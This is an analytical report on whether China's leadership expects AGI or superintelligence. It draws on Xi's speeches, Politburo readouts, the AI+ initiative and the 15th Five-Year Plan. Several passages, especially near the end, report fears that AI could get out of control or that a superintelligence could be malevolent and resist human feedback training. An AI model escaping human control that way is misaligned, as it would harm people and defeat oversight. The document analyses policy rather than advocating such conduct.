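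Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute examined how a March 2025 article in the *People's Daily* used the phrase "paradigm shift". One use was about the boundaries of human wisdom, and another was about upgrading traditional industries. She concluded that policymakers seem willing to accept AGI as long as it is useful to the economy and has basic safeguards. She may well be right, but their willingness to accept AGI doesn't show whether they expect it.

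Loke, one of the sceptics about a Chinese race to AGI, took the phrase "application-oriented" (突出应用导向) in the readout's title as confirmation that China thinks it can win the competition with the United States through adoption. ChinaTalk agreed that the phrase seemed to signal a preference for spreading existing technology, and that Xi had not particularly emphasised AGI. It saw Xi's call for coordinated planning of computing infrastructure as one sign to the contrary, since a national push for general intelligence would probably need something similar. However, the readout mentions data sharing in the same sentence as that call, at the end of a paragraph about industry. Coordinated planning would be just as useful for a network of data centres serving factories and hospitals.

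### What the leaders feared

The Central Committee raised AI safety in the long decision on reform that it adopted in July 2024, resolving to "establish an AI safety supervision system" (建立人工智能安全监管制度). This committed the whole leadership to regulating AI, but it is much weaker evidence of which dangers the leaders had in mind. The clause appears in a passage on public safety, directly after one on cybersecurity and close to others on food, medicines and industrial accidents. *Anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", so the clause can cover hacking and leaked data as well as AI systems that don't follow instructions. ChinaTalk judged in spring 2025 that the clause had not yet produced much.

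Xi went further at the 2025 session, saying that AI brought risks and challenges "never before encountered" (前所未遇). Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, noted that the leadership had not used such strong language about AI's risks before, and that documents at this level seldom devote a whole paragraph to safety. Xi called for systems of "technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response" (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应). He also told officials to hurry with new laws and ethical standards. He had asked for laws in 2018 too, but without the same urgency.

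Specialists disagree about how much to read into this. ChinaTalk compared the wording with papers that a new Chinese safety association circulated at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. One of its proposed tasks was setting early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". ChinaTalk inferred that the ideas of Chinese scientists who worry about such risks had reached the top of the Party.

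Wagner and Zhou were more cautious. They considered it plausible but unconfirmed that the most extreme risks were on the agenda, and the text supports their caution. Similar mechanisms already existed in China's 2021 guidelines on AI ethics and in its national emergency plan, as revised in February 2025, so Xi's drafters did not need a theory of existential risk to write these words. Xi also paired the sentence about risk with a statement that AI brought unprecedented opportunities, and Party documents often pair opportunities with challenges in this way.

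Analysts also disagree about Xi's description of AI as an "international public good" (国际公共产品). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought it echoed a 2024 statement from Venice, in which Chinese and Western scientists called for cooperation against catastrophic AI risks. ChinaTalk pointed out that the scientists' public good was AI *safety*, which protects everyone when any country provides it. Xi was talking about the benefits of AI itself, in a passage about helping poorer countries acquire the technology.

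Other members of the Standing Committee spoke in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. The comparison treats safety as a condition for faster development. A government could hold that view whether it was worried about faulty medical software or superintelligence.

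Li Qiang spoke mainly about access and cooperation at the World AI Conference in July 2025. He proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned against AI becoming an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. He also said that technology must remain under human control however it changes. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, contains the same demand. This is the closest the leaders' language before 2026 comes to a concern with loss of control. But it doesn't necessarily show that they expected AGI, because systems less intelligent than a person, such as a drone that picks its own targets or a program that runs a power grid, would be reason enough to insist on human control.

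### What the readouts leave out

Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the 2025 readout reflected recent changes in the technology. She found no mention of large language models, reasoning models, agents, AGI or superintelligence. The Politburo had used *tongyong rengong zhineng* two years earlier, so the phrase was available and politically safe, but Xi's drafters did not use it. Neither readout gives a date for any future capability or mentions AI improving itself, mass unemployment, thinking machines or loss of control (失控). The last two appear in Xi's keynote speech of July 2026, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）*.

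Chinese scholars who collected Xi's statements on AI reported no forecast of AGI either. In a 2024 article, Yang Xiujun, a professor of Marxism at Shanghai University, sorted the statements into four main themes: strategic opportunity, the power of technology to improve other activities, ethics, and people's livelihoods. Yang praises Xi's far-sighted strategic thinking, and would have had good reason to cite a prediction that machines would equal people as an example of it.

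These absences are better evidence of the message the leadership wanted to send than of what Politburo members say to one another. Study sessions usually last about two hours, but the 2025 readout is roughly a thousand Chinese characters long and takes about five minutes to read aloud. Xinhua reported that the lecturer, the computer-vision specialist Zheng Nanning, made policy suggestions and that the members discussed them, but it published neither the suggestions nor the discussion. Toner wrote that the leaders did not want to put the newer issues at the centre for an outside audience, but said only that this was "perhaps" also true of their own thinking.

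## Did Xi's speeches in 2026 show a new expectation?

In 2026 Xi began to warn more strongly about AI's dangers. In January he told the Politburo that new technologies could get out of control, and in July he applied the same warning to AI in a public speech in Shanghai. His words suggest growing concern about AI systems that act with little supervision. They are much weaker evidence that he expects superintelligence, since he did not predict that machines would overtake people, and most of what he asked for would apply to any powerful and hazardous technology.

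### An "epoch-making" technology?

On 20 January Xi spoke to ministers and provincial leaders at the Central Party School in Beijing. He called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it to the industrial revolution and the early internet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), which relied on the South China Morning Post. The phrase is grander than anything in his earlier study sessions on AI. But neither the phrase nor the comparison appears in the text of the speech that 求是网, *Qiushi*'s website, published on 30 April.

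In that text Xi devotes one passage to AI. He describes a technological revolution, with AI as its leading example, that is creating new ways to produce, live, learn and work, but says it also brings "some latent dangers" (一些潜在隐患). He tells officials to watch two changes, AI and China's shrinking and ageing population. He says such changes are closely connected but does not explain how. Someone who expected machines to do most intellectual work before long could have drawn the obvious connection that a country with such machines would need far fewer workers.

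State television gave AI even less attention. In CCTV's official summary, *Xi Jinping Delivered an Important Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2026), Xi mentions the technological revolution at the same point but doesn't name AI. CCTV's explainer on the main points of the speech doesn't mention AI either.

Xi may still have used the words. Editors prepare his speeches for publication and could have removed them, and other quotations in the Tom's Hardware article, such as a warning against rushing recklessly into new industries, match the official text. But even if the remark is genuine, it shows only how important he thinks AI is. People who see AI as a general-purpose technology also compare it to the industrial revolution, which was epoch-making without machines that could think.

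The speech was mostly about other things. According to *Xi wants top officials focused on manufacturing* (2026), a note on the speech by the research firm Trivium China, Xi made clear that the overarching goal of the new Five-Year Plan was to improve China's already world-beating manufacturing sector. Xi also told officials to weigh costs against returns when they build infrastructure, and not to waste money building too far ahead of need. He made no exception for computing, though he would have had good reason to if he had expected AGI within a few years. He could also have dealt with data centres on another occasion.

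### A warning that the readout left out

Ten days later Xi led a Politburo study session on "future industries", meaning young technologies that China hopes to turn into major sectors. Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026) found that roughly a quarter of the current Politburo's study sessions have been about technology, up from around 15 per cent between 2018 and 2023.

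The official readout came out the next day and appears with a translation in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* (2026). In it, Xi tells officials to "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险). The full text of his speech, which was public by June, includes examples that the January readout left out. Xi asks officials to prepare in advance for "new types of risk" (新型风险), such as technology getting out of control (技术失控), ethical failures and the misuse of data.

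Loss of control may have come up at the April 2025 session on AI even though the readout doesn't mention it. The two versions of the January speech show that Xi can raise the subject with the Politburo months before the public hears of it.

The January warning was not specifically about AI, however. Xi's priorities were quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and nuclear fusion, brain–computer interfaces, embodied intelligence and 6G mobile networks. Only embodied intelligence is plainly a kind of AI, and he did not mention AGI. The warning could also apply to biomanufacturing, since engineered microbes can get out of control too.

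He also asked for systems for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, the same three he had requested for AI in April 2025. ChinaTalk had connected the earlier wording with scientists' fears of an AI catastrophe. But Xi has now used it for hydrogen and 6G too, so it looks more like a stock formula for managing any new technology.

Xi wanted officials to start with what was easier and nearer, explore several technical routes and adjust as they went. He did not ask them to bet on a single breakthrough, and he wanted local governments to stop "burning money" (烧钱) on fashionable projects. He was bolder about technologies that foreigners could cut off, and called for "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) there, but China would want to escape foreign pressure whether or not AGI was coming. He also told officials to study the frontier of science themselves, and repeated an old warning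 that leaders who did not follow new technology were like blind men feeling an elephant.

### The World AI Conference speech

On 17 July Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It was his first in-person appearance at the event since it began in 2018 (Ma, 2026, *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*). In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati ranked the speech among his most significant public statements on AI.

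Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, wrote that Xi had also addressed AI safety more substantively at a national science and technology conference a few days earlier. Lu does not quote those remarks, so it is hard to tell which dangers Xi had in mind.

The government published the full Shanghai speech in Chinese and in English, with the English version titled *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (2026). Xi did not mention AGI, superintelligence or AI that improves itself, and he gave no date for any future capability. He would be unlikely to reveal such a forecast in a keynote to foreign guests. But because this is the full text, the omissions were made by Xi and his speechwriters, whereas omissions in a readout may have been made by whoever summarized the speech.

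Before turning to AI, Xi mentioned the steam engine, electricity and the internet, three standard examples of general-purpose technologies. He then posed four questions that he said humanity had to face: how people could get along with thinking machines, how to guarantee security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance could keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone could benefit while the divide between those with and without the technology keeps widening. Later he called AI a new engine of economic growth.

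Several of his phrases lose some of their meaning in the official English translation. *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026), a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, renders the opening question more closely.

| Chinese text | Official English | Closer to the Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？ | "How to get along with thinking machines?" | When machines begin to think, how are humans to get along with them? |
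| 人工智能应当成为人类的可信工具 | "AI should be a trusted tool for humanity" | AI should become a tool that humanity can trust |
| 内生和衍生风险 | "inherent and secondary risks" | Risks that arise within AI, and risks that follow from it |
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | (The faster AI advances,) the more promptly we must improve measures against loss of control |
| 千里马既跑得快又跑得稳 | "gallops with both speed and stability" | The thousand-*li* horse runs both fast and steadily |

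Xi probably meant "When machines begin to think" as a description of machines that already seem to reason, though the phrase sounds like a forecast. It opens the first of four questions that all begin with 当 ("when"), and the other three describe things that are already happening, such as algorithms taking part in decisions. Xi had also credited robots with autonomous thinking in 2014, when no machine came close to AGI.

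The newer idea is that people will have to get along with such machines, which treats them as more than equipment. This fits an expectation of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, but it would also fit an expectation of superintelligence. Xi's answer, a few lines later, is that AI should become humanity's trusted tool. Some people who expect superintelligence hope for the same thing, though it may seem a strange hope for something far more capable than its owners.

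In the main part of the speech, Xi proposed that countries share technology openly, keep AI secure and under human control, protect the diversity of cultures, and agree on common rules with an important role for the United Nations. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) summarises these four proposals, including the demand for human control, but omits the phrase "loss of control", which Xi used only near the end of the speech. Foreign reporters focused more on who would share in the technology. Ma's report began with Xi's warning about injustice to poorer countries. Vaid's *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (2026) began with Xi's call for cooperation and his objection to any one country dominating the industry.

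In the proposal about cultures, Xi said that "humanity's common values" should shape the values of AI. He had just said that AI should not erode the world's civilisations, so he was probably thinking of systems that spread one country's culture to all the others. A government could have that worry about today's chatbots without expecting AGI. His words could also describe alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, but the context makes that reading less likely.

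Xi's horse metaphor is no stronger evidence of a new expectation. A thousand-*li* horse is a traditional Chinese image of outstanding ability, and Xi used it while praising China's laws and ethical rules for AI. Ding Xuexiang had made much the same point at Davos with a metaphor about a car and its brakes. Xi drew no attention to the fact that a horse, unlike a car, has a will of its own and can bolt.

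### What might get out of control?

Arcesati considers the July speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control (失控) as a risk specific to AI. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable" (可控), but she points out that this word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks "loss of control" is best understood as AI systems themselves going wrong, which makes it a more informative phrase.

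Xi also tied the danger to the pace of progress. In the Chinese text, he said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly governments must improve their safeguards. People who fear an intelligence explosion argue similarly, because they expect capability to outrun safety, but the same reasoning applies to software agents that spend money or operate machinery, and even to faster cars. Xi spoke of improving measures, which suggests he thought competent regulators could handle the problem. His sentence is good evidence that he thinks progress is making AI more hazardous, but little evidence of how capable he expects it to become.

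The phrase "inherent and secondary risks" is a better clue to the kind of hazard Xi had in mind. The Chinese word for "inherent" (内生) means arising from within. An inherent risk would be a model behaving unpredictably because of how developers built it, while a secondary risk would be people using a reliable model to commit mass fraud. Arcesati sees the distinction as one sign that Xi might be worried about flaws in the design of models. Lu was struck by its prominence, since Chinese leaders had usually left safety to the end of their remarks or mentioned it in passing.

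Neither of them concludes that Xi fears superintelligence. Arcesati cautions that neither the speech nor other policy signals clearly show that China's leaders share international AI safety researchers' concern about alignment. She contrasts the Western debate about existential risk with an essay that the Party's leading theory journal published the day before the speech. In that essay, human control also meant preserving people's judgement and power.

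The setting suggests that Xi had AI agents in mind. Agents were the theme of the conference, where Samm Sacks of the research institute New America heard speakers debate whether agents should have legal status and be liable for what they do. Another question was whether humanoid robots should carry lifelong identity numbers so that the authorities could monitor them. Around the same time, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released an initiative on the global governance of agents. A leader whose officials were working on such questions would have reason to talk about thinking machines, algorithms in decision-making and loss of control, even if he had never thought about superintelligence.

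Diplomacy could also explain some of the language. Lu thinks that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged behind American ones. In Lu's view, now that the gap has narrowed and China wants to lead on global rules, it has to show that it shares other countries' worries. Lu mentions the more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state who signed a call for international "red lines" on AI in 2025. On this account, Xi was partly addressing people like them. Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

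The January speech is evidence against a purely diplomatic explanation. Xi warned the Politburo about technology getting out of control, and officials kept the remark out of the readout. So he did not invent the phrase for foreigners, although he may have chosen Shanghai as the place to apply it to AI because foreigners were listening.

### Open models and weather warnings

Xi's offers in Shanghai were modest. Over five years, China would provide 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and help 30 countries use an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. It would also build centres for applying AI with six international groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. He presented a new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, as fulfilling a proposal China made the year before. All of this helps countries use AI that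 already exists, and makes sense whatever Xi expects from later systems.

At home, Xi measured success in similar terms, announcing that the core industries of China's "smart economy" (智能经济) had passed 1 trillion yuan. The 2017 plan set that figure as the 2030 target for the core AI industry, so if the two categories are comparable, China met the target about four years early. Xi then praised intelligent manufacturing and smart devices in people's homes.

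Xi's support for open source is better evidence of what he expects. Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, and Xi encouraged countries to continue sharing. A leader who expected superintelligence would have reason to stop this, though he might allow it for a while if he thought China was behind and openness would help it catch up.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects Xi to keep supporting open source for now, despite the safety concerns, because the scarcity of cheap American open models gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. She also expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish, because the speech showed that AI regulation had become a higher priority within the government.

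Such rules would not necessarily mean that officials fear superintelligence. By July, the press was already reporting that Beijing might restrict foreign access to some Chinese open models. Arcesati could not tell whether officials were worried about models that disobey people or about Chinese know-how leaking abroad.

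## What kind of AI do the AI+ initiative and the 15th Five-Year Plan prepare for?

The AI+ initiative of August 2025 and the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mostly prepare China for AI that works alongside people in factories, clinics, schools and offices. The plan also has a short clause on general AI, which gives the idea a higher place in official policy than it had before. But the clause has no target, budget or responsible body, and the plan assumes in its chapters on jobs, education and pensions that people will still do most of the country's intellectual work in 2030.

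### What the AI+ initiative counts

The State Council set out the AI+ initiative in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It called the document "opinions" (意见), the Chinese government's term for a type of instruction to lower officials. The document lists six priority fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. In these fields, officials are to promote AI in crop breeding, industrial design, elder care, disaster warning and many other areas.

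The best-known targets in the opinions are adoption rates of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030 for "new-generation smart terminals, agents and the like" (新一代智能终端、智能体等). The published English translation has "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, but the Chinese text uses the same term, 应用普及率, for both. The State Council does not explain what the rates measure. They could be percentages of people, households, firms or devices, and each would give a different result.

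The category is also very broad. The State Council's examples of smart terminals include AI phones and computers, connected cars, home devices and wearables, so China might get most of the way to 90 per cent through people replacing their phones. It could meet the target with AI only slightly better than today's, and developing AGI would not guarantee success. The figures are good evidence that the government wants AI to spread quickly, but almost no evidence of how capable it expects AI to become.

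Local officials have treated the percentages as targets to beat. In December 2025 Chongqing promised in its AI+ plan to pass 70 per cent in 2026 and 80 per cent in 2027. The city's AI plan for 2026 to 2030, issued in July 2026, keeps the national figure of 90 per cent for 2030 and adds a target of 250 billion yuan for the core industries of its smart economy. National ministries have also added numerical targets. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), issued jointly with seven other bodies, tells officials to select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", in CSET's translation.

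The State Council expects China to have fully entered a new stage of "smart economy and smart society" (智能经济和智能社会) by 2035, but it sets no numerical target for that year. It describes a society of human–machine collaboration (人机协同). Pupils would learn with virtual teachers, doctors would use AI to help with diagnosis, and farmers would have drones and robots. AI agents would do jobs that are dangerous or short of workers.

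The State Council wants a public security system that covers "natural persons, digital humans and intelligent robots" (自然人、数字人、智能机器人), which suggests that officials also expect machines to act more independently. However, delivery robots and online avatars would be enough to justify this wording.

The boldest language is in the opening paragraph, where the State Council hopes for a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces and profound changes in the relations of production (生产关系), the Marxist term for how people own and organise production. Someone who expected AGI might well write this, but the sentence also suits a general-purpose technology, since Marx thought the steam mill had changed the relations of production too. The Five-Year Plan keeps the phrase "revolutionary leap" but replaces "relations of production" with 生产方式, which can simply mean "ways of producing".

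### From the Party's recommendations to the plan

The Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the Five-Year Plan on 23 October 2025. Government drafters then expanded them into a 62-chapter outline, which the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved in March 2026.

The recommendations have only a short passage on AI. It calls for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology, full implementation of the AI+ initiative, and an effort to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications (抢占人工智能产业应用制高点). The outline keeps these aims, often word for word, and adds detail on computing, data, models and regulation. The clause on general AI is one of the additions. The leadership also approved the outline, so the clause is official policy, but the Central Committee did not include it in its own priorities in October.

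The passages in the two government documents that bear most directly on general AI, new model architectures and frontier research are all brief.

| Document | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| AI+ opinions, on models | 支持多路径技术探索和模型基础架构创新 | Support the exploration of several technical paths and innovation in basic model architecture |
| AI+ opinions, on talent | 鼓励积极探索人工智能"无人区" | Encourage active exploration of AI's "no man's land" |
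| Outline, on computing | 论证建设超大规模智算集群 | Assess the case for building ultra-large AI computing clusters |
| Outline, on models | 推进人工智能模型架构改进、算法优化 | Improve AI model architectures and optimise algorithms |
| Outline, on models | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | Explore paths for developing general AI |
| Outline, list of frontier projects, under AI | 加快模型基础架构探索创新 | Speed up exploration and innovation in basic model architecture |
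| Outline, list of frontier projects, under brain science | 构建类脑通用智能系统 | Build a brain-inspired general intelligence system |

The clause on general AI is twelve characters long. That is less than half of one per cent of the outline's part on "digital China", which has roughly 3,000 characters and contains most of the AI text. The draft that delegates received in March mentioned AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*.

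The clause probably refers to something more ambitious than chatbots. The outline's next sentence tells officials to develop general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and models for particular industries. As Qian noticed, this separates general AI from the large models that already exist. The word "paths" also suggests this, because officials would not need to look for paths to a technology that companies already sell. The clause is therefore better evidence than the Politburo's 2023 sentence for the view that official policy treats AGI, or something like it, as a possible future technology.

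It is much weaker evidence that anyone expects AGI soon. "Explore" (探索) is a cautious verb, which the drafters also use for introducing spring and autumn school holidays. They are far more definite about other technologies that do not yet work. For nuclear fusion, the outline calls for experiments with burning deuterium–tritium plasma and names the components to develop. For quantum computing, it calls for a fault-tolerant universal computer. The AI entry in the same list covers chips, basic software, new model architectures, interpretable algorithms and safety technology, but not general AI.

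The instruction on brain-inspired intelligence is firmer, since researchers are to "build" such a system. It continues an interest already prominent in the 2017 plan. But it comes at the end of an entry otherwise about understanding the brain and treating its diseases, and the drafters set no date for the system and no standard for judging whether it was general.

The repeated calls for new architectures are harder to interpret. A government might want them because it thinks today's models will not lead to AGI and hopes to find something that will. It might equally want models that need fewer advanced chips. The State Council follows its call for new architectures with a request for more efficient ways to train and run models, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. It also encourages entering the "no man's land", a phrase Xi used in 2018, but does so in a paragraph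 about developing and keeping talented people.

The plan's drafters were more cautious about computing than the State Council had been seven months earlier. The State Council's AI+ opinions call for faster technical breakthroughs and engineering work on ultra-large clusters, the kind companies use to train the most capable models. The outline of the plan calls only for an assessment of whether to build them. Someone convinced that AGI was close would probably have wanted to start building, although a shortage of chips could also explain the hesitation. The outline reserves "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) for a list that includes chips, machine tools and biomanufacturing but not AI models.

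None of the passages in the table has a numerical target, a budget or a named body attached to it. The missing target is less revealing than it seems, because general AI has no agreed measure. Five-year plans are compromises among many ministries and provinces, and their drafters favour things that officials can measure, such as the 500,000 advanced 5G base stations in this one. The outline also omits the AI+ initiative's adoption targets of 70 and 90 per cent, and none of the plan's 20 headline indicators is about AI. The closest is core digital industries' share of GDP, which the government wants to raise from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent by 2030.

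The lack of a body responsible for general AI is more informative. The State Council put the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, in charge of coordinating AI+, and ministries and cities have since written their own AI+ plans. The outline doesn't assign anyone to coordinate general AI. It does promise more detailed national plans for particular fields, as well as major science projects aimed at 2035, so the government could still give someone that role.

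### Adoption over AGI, or both together?

In *China's AI Strategy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Rinehart (2025) argued that China's leaders had chosen adoption over AGI, and that China was racing to embed AI throughout its economy while Americans concentrated on AGI. Rinehart relied on the emphasis on applications at Xi's April 2025 study session and on ChinaTalk's report that most delegates at an annual session of the legislature saw AGI as distant and detached from China's economic reality. The Wire China drew a similar contrast between Beijing's long-term development goals and Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

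Rinehart wrote before the AI+ opinions and the Five-Year Plan appeared, and both support his account of China's priorities. The chapter on applying AI in the Plan's outline is about twice as long as the one on computing, models and data. But a preference for adoption does not show what the leaders expect. A government could believe that AGI will arrive in ten years and still want better factories in the meantime, particularly if it hoped they would fund the research.

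Rinehart also reports that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked a panel in Washington why Xi had not found even a slight American lead nearly intolerable, if he listened to what American laboratories say about AI transforming the economy. Xi may not believe the laboratories. He may also think that Chinese companies can catch up, or that he has no good way to stop the Americans.

A Jamestown Foundation essay published five weeks after the AI+ opinions treats adoption and AGI as compatible goals. It describes two pillars, diffusion, which brings revenue and political legitimacy, and research, which gives China control of the most advanced technology. The outline supports part of this argument. Its drafters want companies to use "high-value scenarios" (高价值场景) to improve their models as well as to sell them, so they see application and research as helping each other.

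Jamestown also claims that the AI+ opinions made "applied AGI" a benchmark of national modernisation. The phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* does not appear in the opinions, so the claim depends on treating other terms as substitutes for it. For example, the State Council wants to cultivate "AI-native enterprises" (智能原生企业). Jamestown describes these as firms whose operating logic is rooted in general intelligence, but the Chinese text describes that logic only as based on AI, so a company that built its whole business around today's chatbots would qualify.

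At a meeting at the industry ministry in June 2025, officials discussed how to plan for general-purpose and industry-specific large models. Jamestown also concluded from this that AGI had been written into national industrial strategy. The Five-Year Plan has since put general-purpose models and AGI in separate sentences, which makes it harder to count every mention of general-purpose models as a mention of AGI. Jamestown links AGI to the 2027, 2030 and 2035 milestones too, but the numerical targets for those dates concern smart devices and agents.

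The plan nevertheless provides some support for Jamestown's view that was not available when Jamestown published. General AI now appears in a document of the highest rank, close to the instructions on diffusion, as one would expect if the leaders saw the two as compatible. But Jamestown describes AGI as a top-priority project, whereas the plan makes it one research direction among many.

Miao Wei, a former minister of industry and information technology, published an article on AI in the *People's Daily* on 11 March 2026, while the legislature was considering the plan. The newsletter Tracking People's Daily translated it as *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026). Miao calls generative AI an important step towards AGI, which he says nobody has yet achieved. He therefore seems to regard AGI as achievable. But he also praises China's strength in going "from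 1 to N", meaning the large-scale use of existing inventions, and according to the newsletter he wants policy to treat AI as a matter of industrial innovation. The article does not commit the leadership, because Miao wrote it under his own name after retiring as minister.

### Planning for human-level AI by 2030

The Five-Year Plan runs to the end of 2030, so it is a more direct test of leaders' expectations than the argument over adoption. Planners who expected AI to match people at most intellectual work by then would have needed to prepare for large changes in employment, education, pensions and security. The plan covers all four subjects, so some of these preparations would be hard to leave out.

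Both documents show signs of real concern about jobs. The outline orders a system for surveying and responding to AI's effects on employment, with support for people to keep their jobs or retrain for new ones. The AI+ opinions go a little further by telling officials to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards uses that create work. These measures are more specific than the promises of retraining in the 2017 plan.

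But the changes they prepare for are fairly modest. The government aims to keep urban unemployment below 5.5 per cent, slightly above the 2025 figure of 5.2 per cent, and expects household incomes to grow in step with GDP. It also wants wages to make up a larger share of national income. If machines could do most intellectual work, wages would probably come under pressure. The target might be meant to resist that pressure, but the drafters' chapter on income does not mention AI. Elsewhere they ask for better safeguards against mass unemployment (规模性失业), again without linking it to AI.

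Miao is also calm about employment. He compares AI to earlier technologies and, according to Tracking People's Daily, recommends stronger social security and more training. The newsletter argues that he is too optimistic because AI threatens more than dirty and dangerous work.

The plans for professional work are especially hard to reconcile with an expectation of AGI by 2030. The government wants the number of doctors per 1,000 people to rise from 3.1 to 3.7 and the number of nurses from 4.3 to 5.1, both increases of almost a fifth. A country with AGI might still want more doctors, because patients need physical care and may prefer a human. But a planner who expected machines to match doctors at diagnosis within five years would have had reason to reconsider the ratio of doctors to nurses, and the targets leave it almost unchanged.

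The government plans to raise the enrolment rate in higher education to 65 per cent and add at least 100,000 undergraduate places at leading universities. It wants many more students in AI and chip design, and more teaching of critical thinking. In its opinions, the State Council also calls for schools to focus less on passing on knowledge and more on developing abilities, which is sensible when chatbots can answer most exam questions. A government that expected AI to do most of the work graduates do by 2030 might have made the same change to teaching, but it would probably have been less confident about expanding universities.

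The pension chapters are about ageing. The government will continue to raise the retirement age gradually, look for more jobs that suit older people, and move more state-owned assets into the social security fund. The asset transfer would help if AI shifted income from workers to company owners, but a shrinking workforce is enough to explain it. Xi mentioned a link between AI and ageing in January 2026. The drafters only partly explain it, by proposing robots where workers are scarce and smart devices in care homes.

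The long-term growth target is similarly modest. The government aims to double GDP per head between 2020 and 2035, which requires average growth of about 4.7 per cent a year. Economists disagree about how much AGI would speed up growth, and governments like targets they can meet, but nothing in this target suggests that planners expect the supply of skilled work to suddenly become almost unlimited.

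The outline calls for managing AI's risks throughout its life cycle and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, wording that Xi had used in 2025. It names misuse of data, deepfakes and leaks of private information as abuses. The State Council's opinions add opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic discrimination. All of these are problems with existing AI. The outline does not use the term "loss of control" (失控), although Xi had used it when addressing the Politburo less than two months before the legislature approved the plan.

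The government promises an open-source system open to the world, whereas a planner worried about human-level AI might have restricted access to the strongest models. Such a planner might also have required tests for dangerous abilities. The government does want a system for evaluating what models can do, but the State Council presents it as a way to improve them. The military chapters call for unmanned and intelligent forces and for defences against them, but do not suggest that the first to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

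These omissions are moderately strong evidence that the leadership as a body did not expect human-level AI by 2030, or at least did not plan for it. A leader who did expect it might have kept quiet to avoid alarming workers, and the officials responsible for pensions or universities may have written their parts without asking anyone about AI. Some preparations could also be secret, but the plan covers almost every area of government, so secrecy would have to explain many omissions.

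The test is much less informative about longer timelines. A leader who expected AGI in 2035 or 2040 could have approved every chapter, including the clause on exploring paths to AGI. Leaders can also change course before 2030. The outline provides for a mid-term evaluation, after which the State Council may, with the Party leadership's consent, submit changes to the legislature's standing committee for approval.

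## What do Party journals and official newspapers say about superintelligence?

China's Party journals and official newspapers printed sharply different views of advanced AI in 2026. In June, a professor wrote in one Party magazine that AI was only a new kind of production tool. In November, an author in the Party's leading theory journal, *Qiushi* (求是), warned that AI might threaten human survival. Such texts show that the Party lets its publications discuss superintelligence and its dangers. They are much weaker evidence that the top leadership expects superintelligence, because no leader signed them and they contradict each other.

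### A tool or a living thing?

On 9 January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Committee, printed a dialogue titled "Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence" (为何全球关注超级人工智能). Peng Fei, one of the paper's commentators, interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. A month later *China Daily*, the state's main English-language newspaper, ran excerpts as *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry".

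In *Superintelligence development*, Macau Post Daily's reprint of the English text, Zeng treats AGI and superintelligence as different in kind. He says AGI usually means an information-processing tool that has many uses and approaches or reaches the human level. Superintelligence, as he defines it, would surpass people in every respect and resemble a living being. It would develop its own consciousness, and people would often not understand its thoughts or actions. People hope it will be "super-altruistic", but Zeng asks what would happen if it turned out "super-malevolent".

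This is a demanding definition of superintelligence, since a machine could outperform people at everything without being conscious. But it helps with interpreting official language. Chinese officials often call AI a tool, and Xi said in Shanghai in July that it should become one that humanity can trust. Zeng's AGI is also a tool, so an official who calls AI a tool may still expect it to reach the human level. The word is only weak evidence that the official doesn't expect superintelligence.

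In the Chinese text in 人民日报 (2026), the *People's Daily*, Zeng also warns that reinforcement learning from human feedback may well fail with superintelligence. Developers steer their models partly through this method, in which people judge a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Zeng thinks it would be safer for a superintelligent system to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself than for people to rely only on instilling rules from outside.

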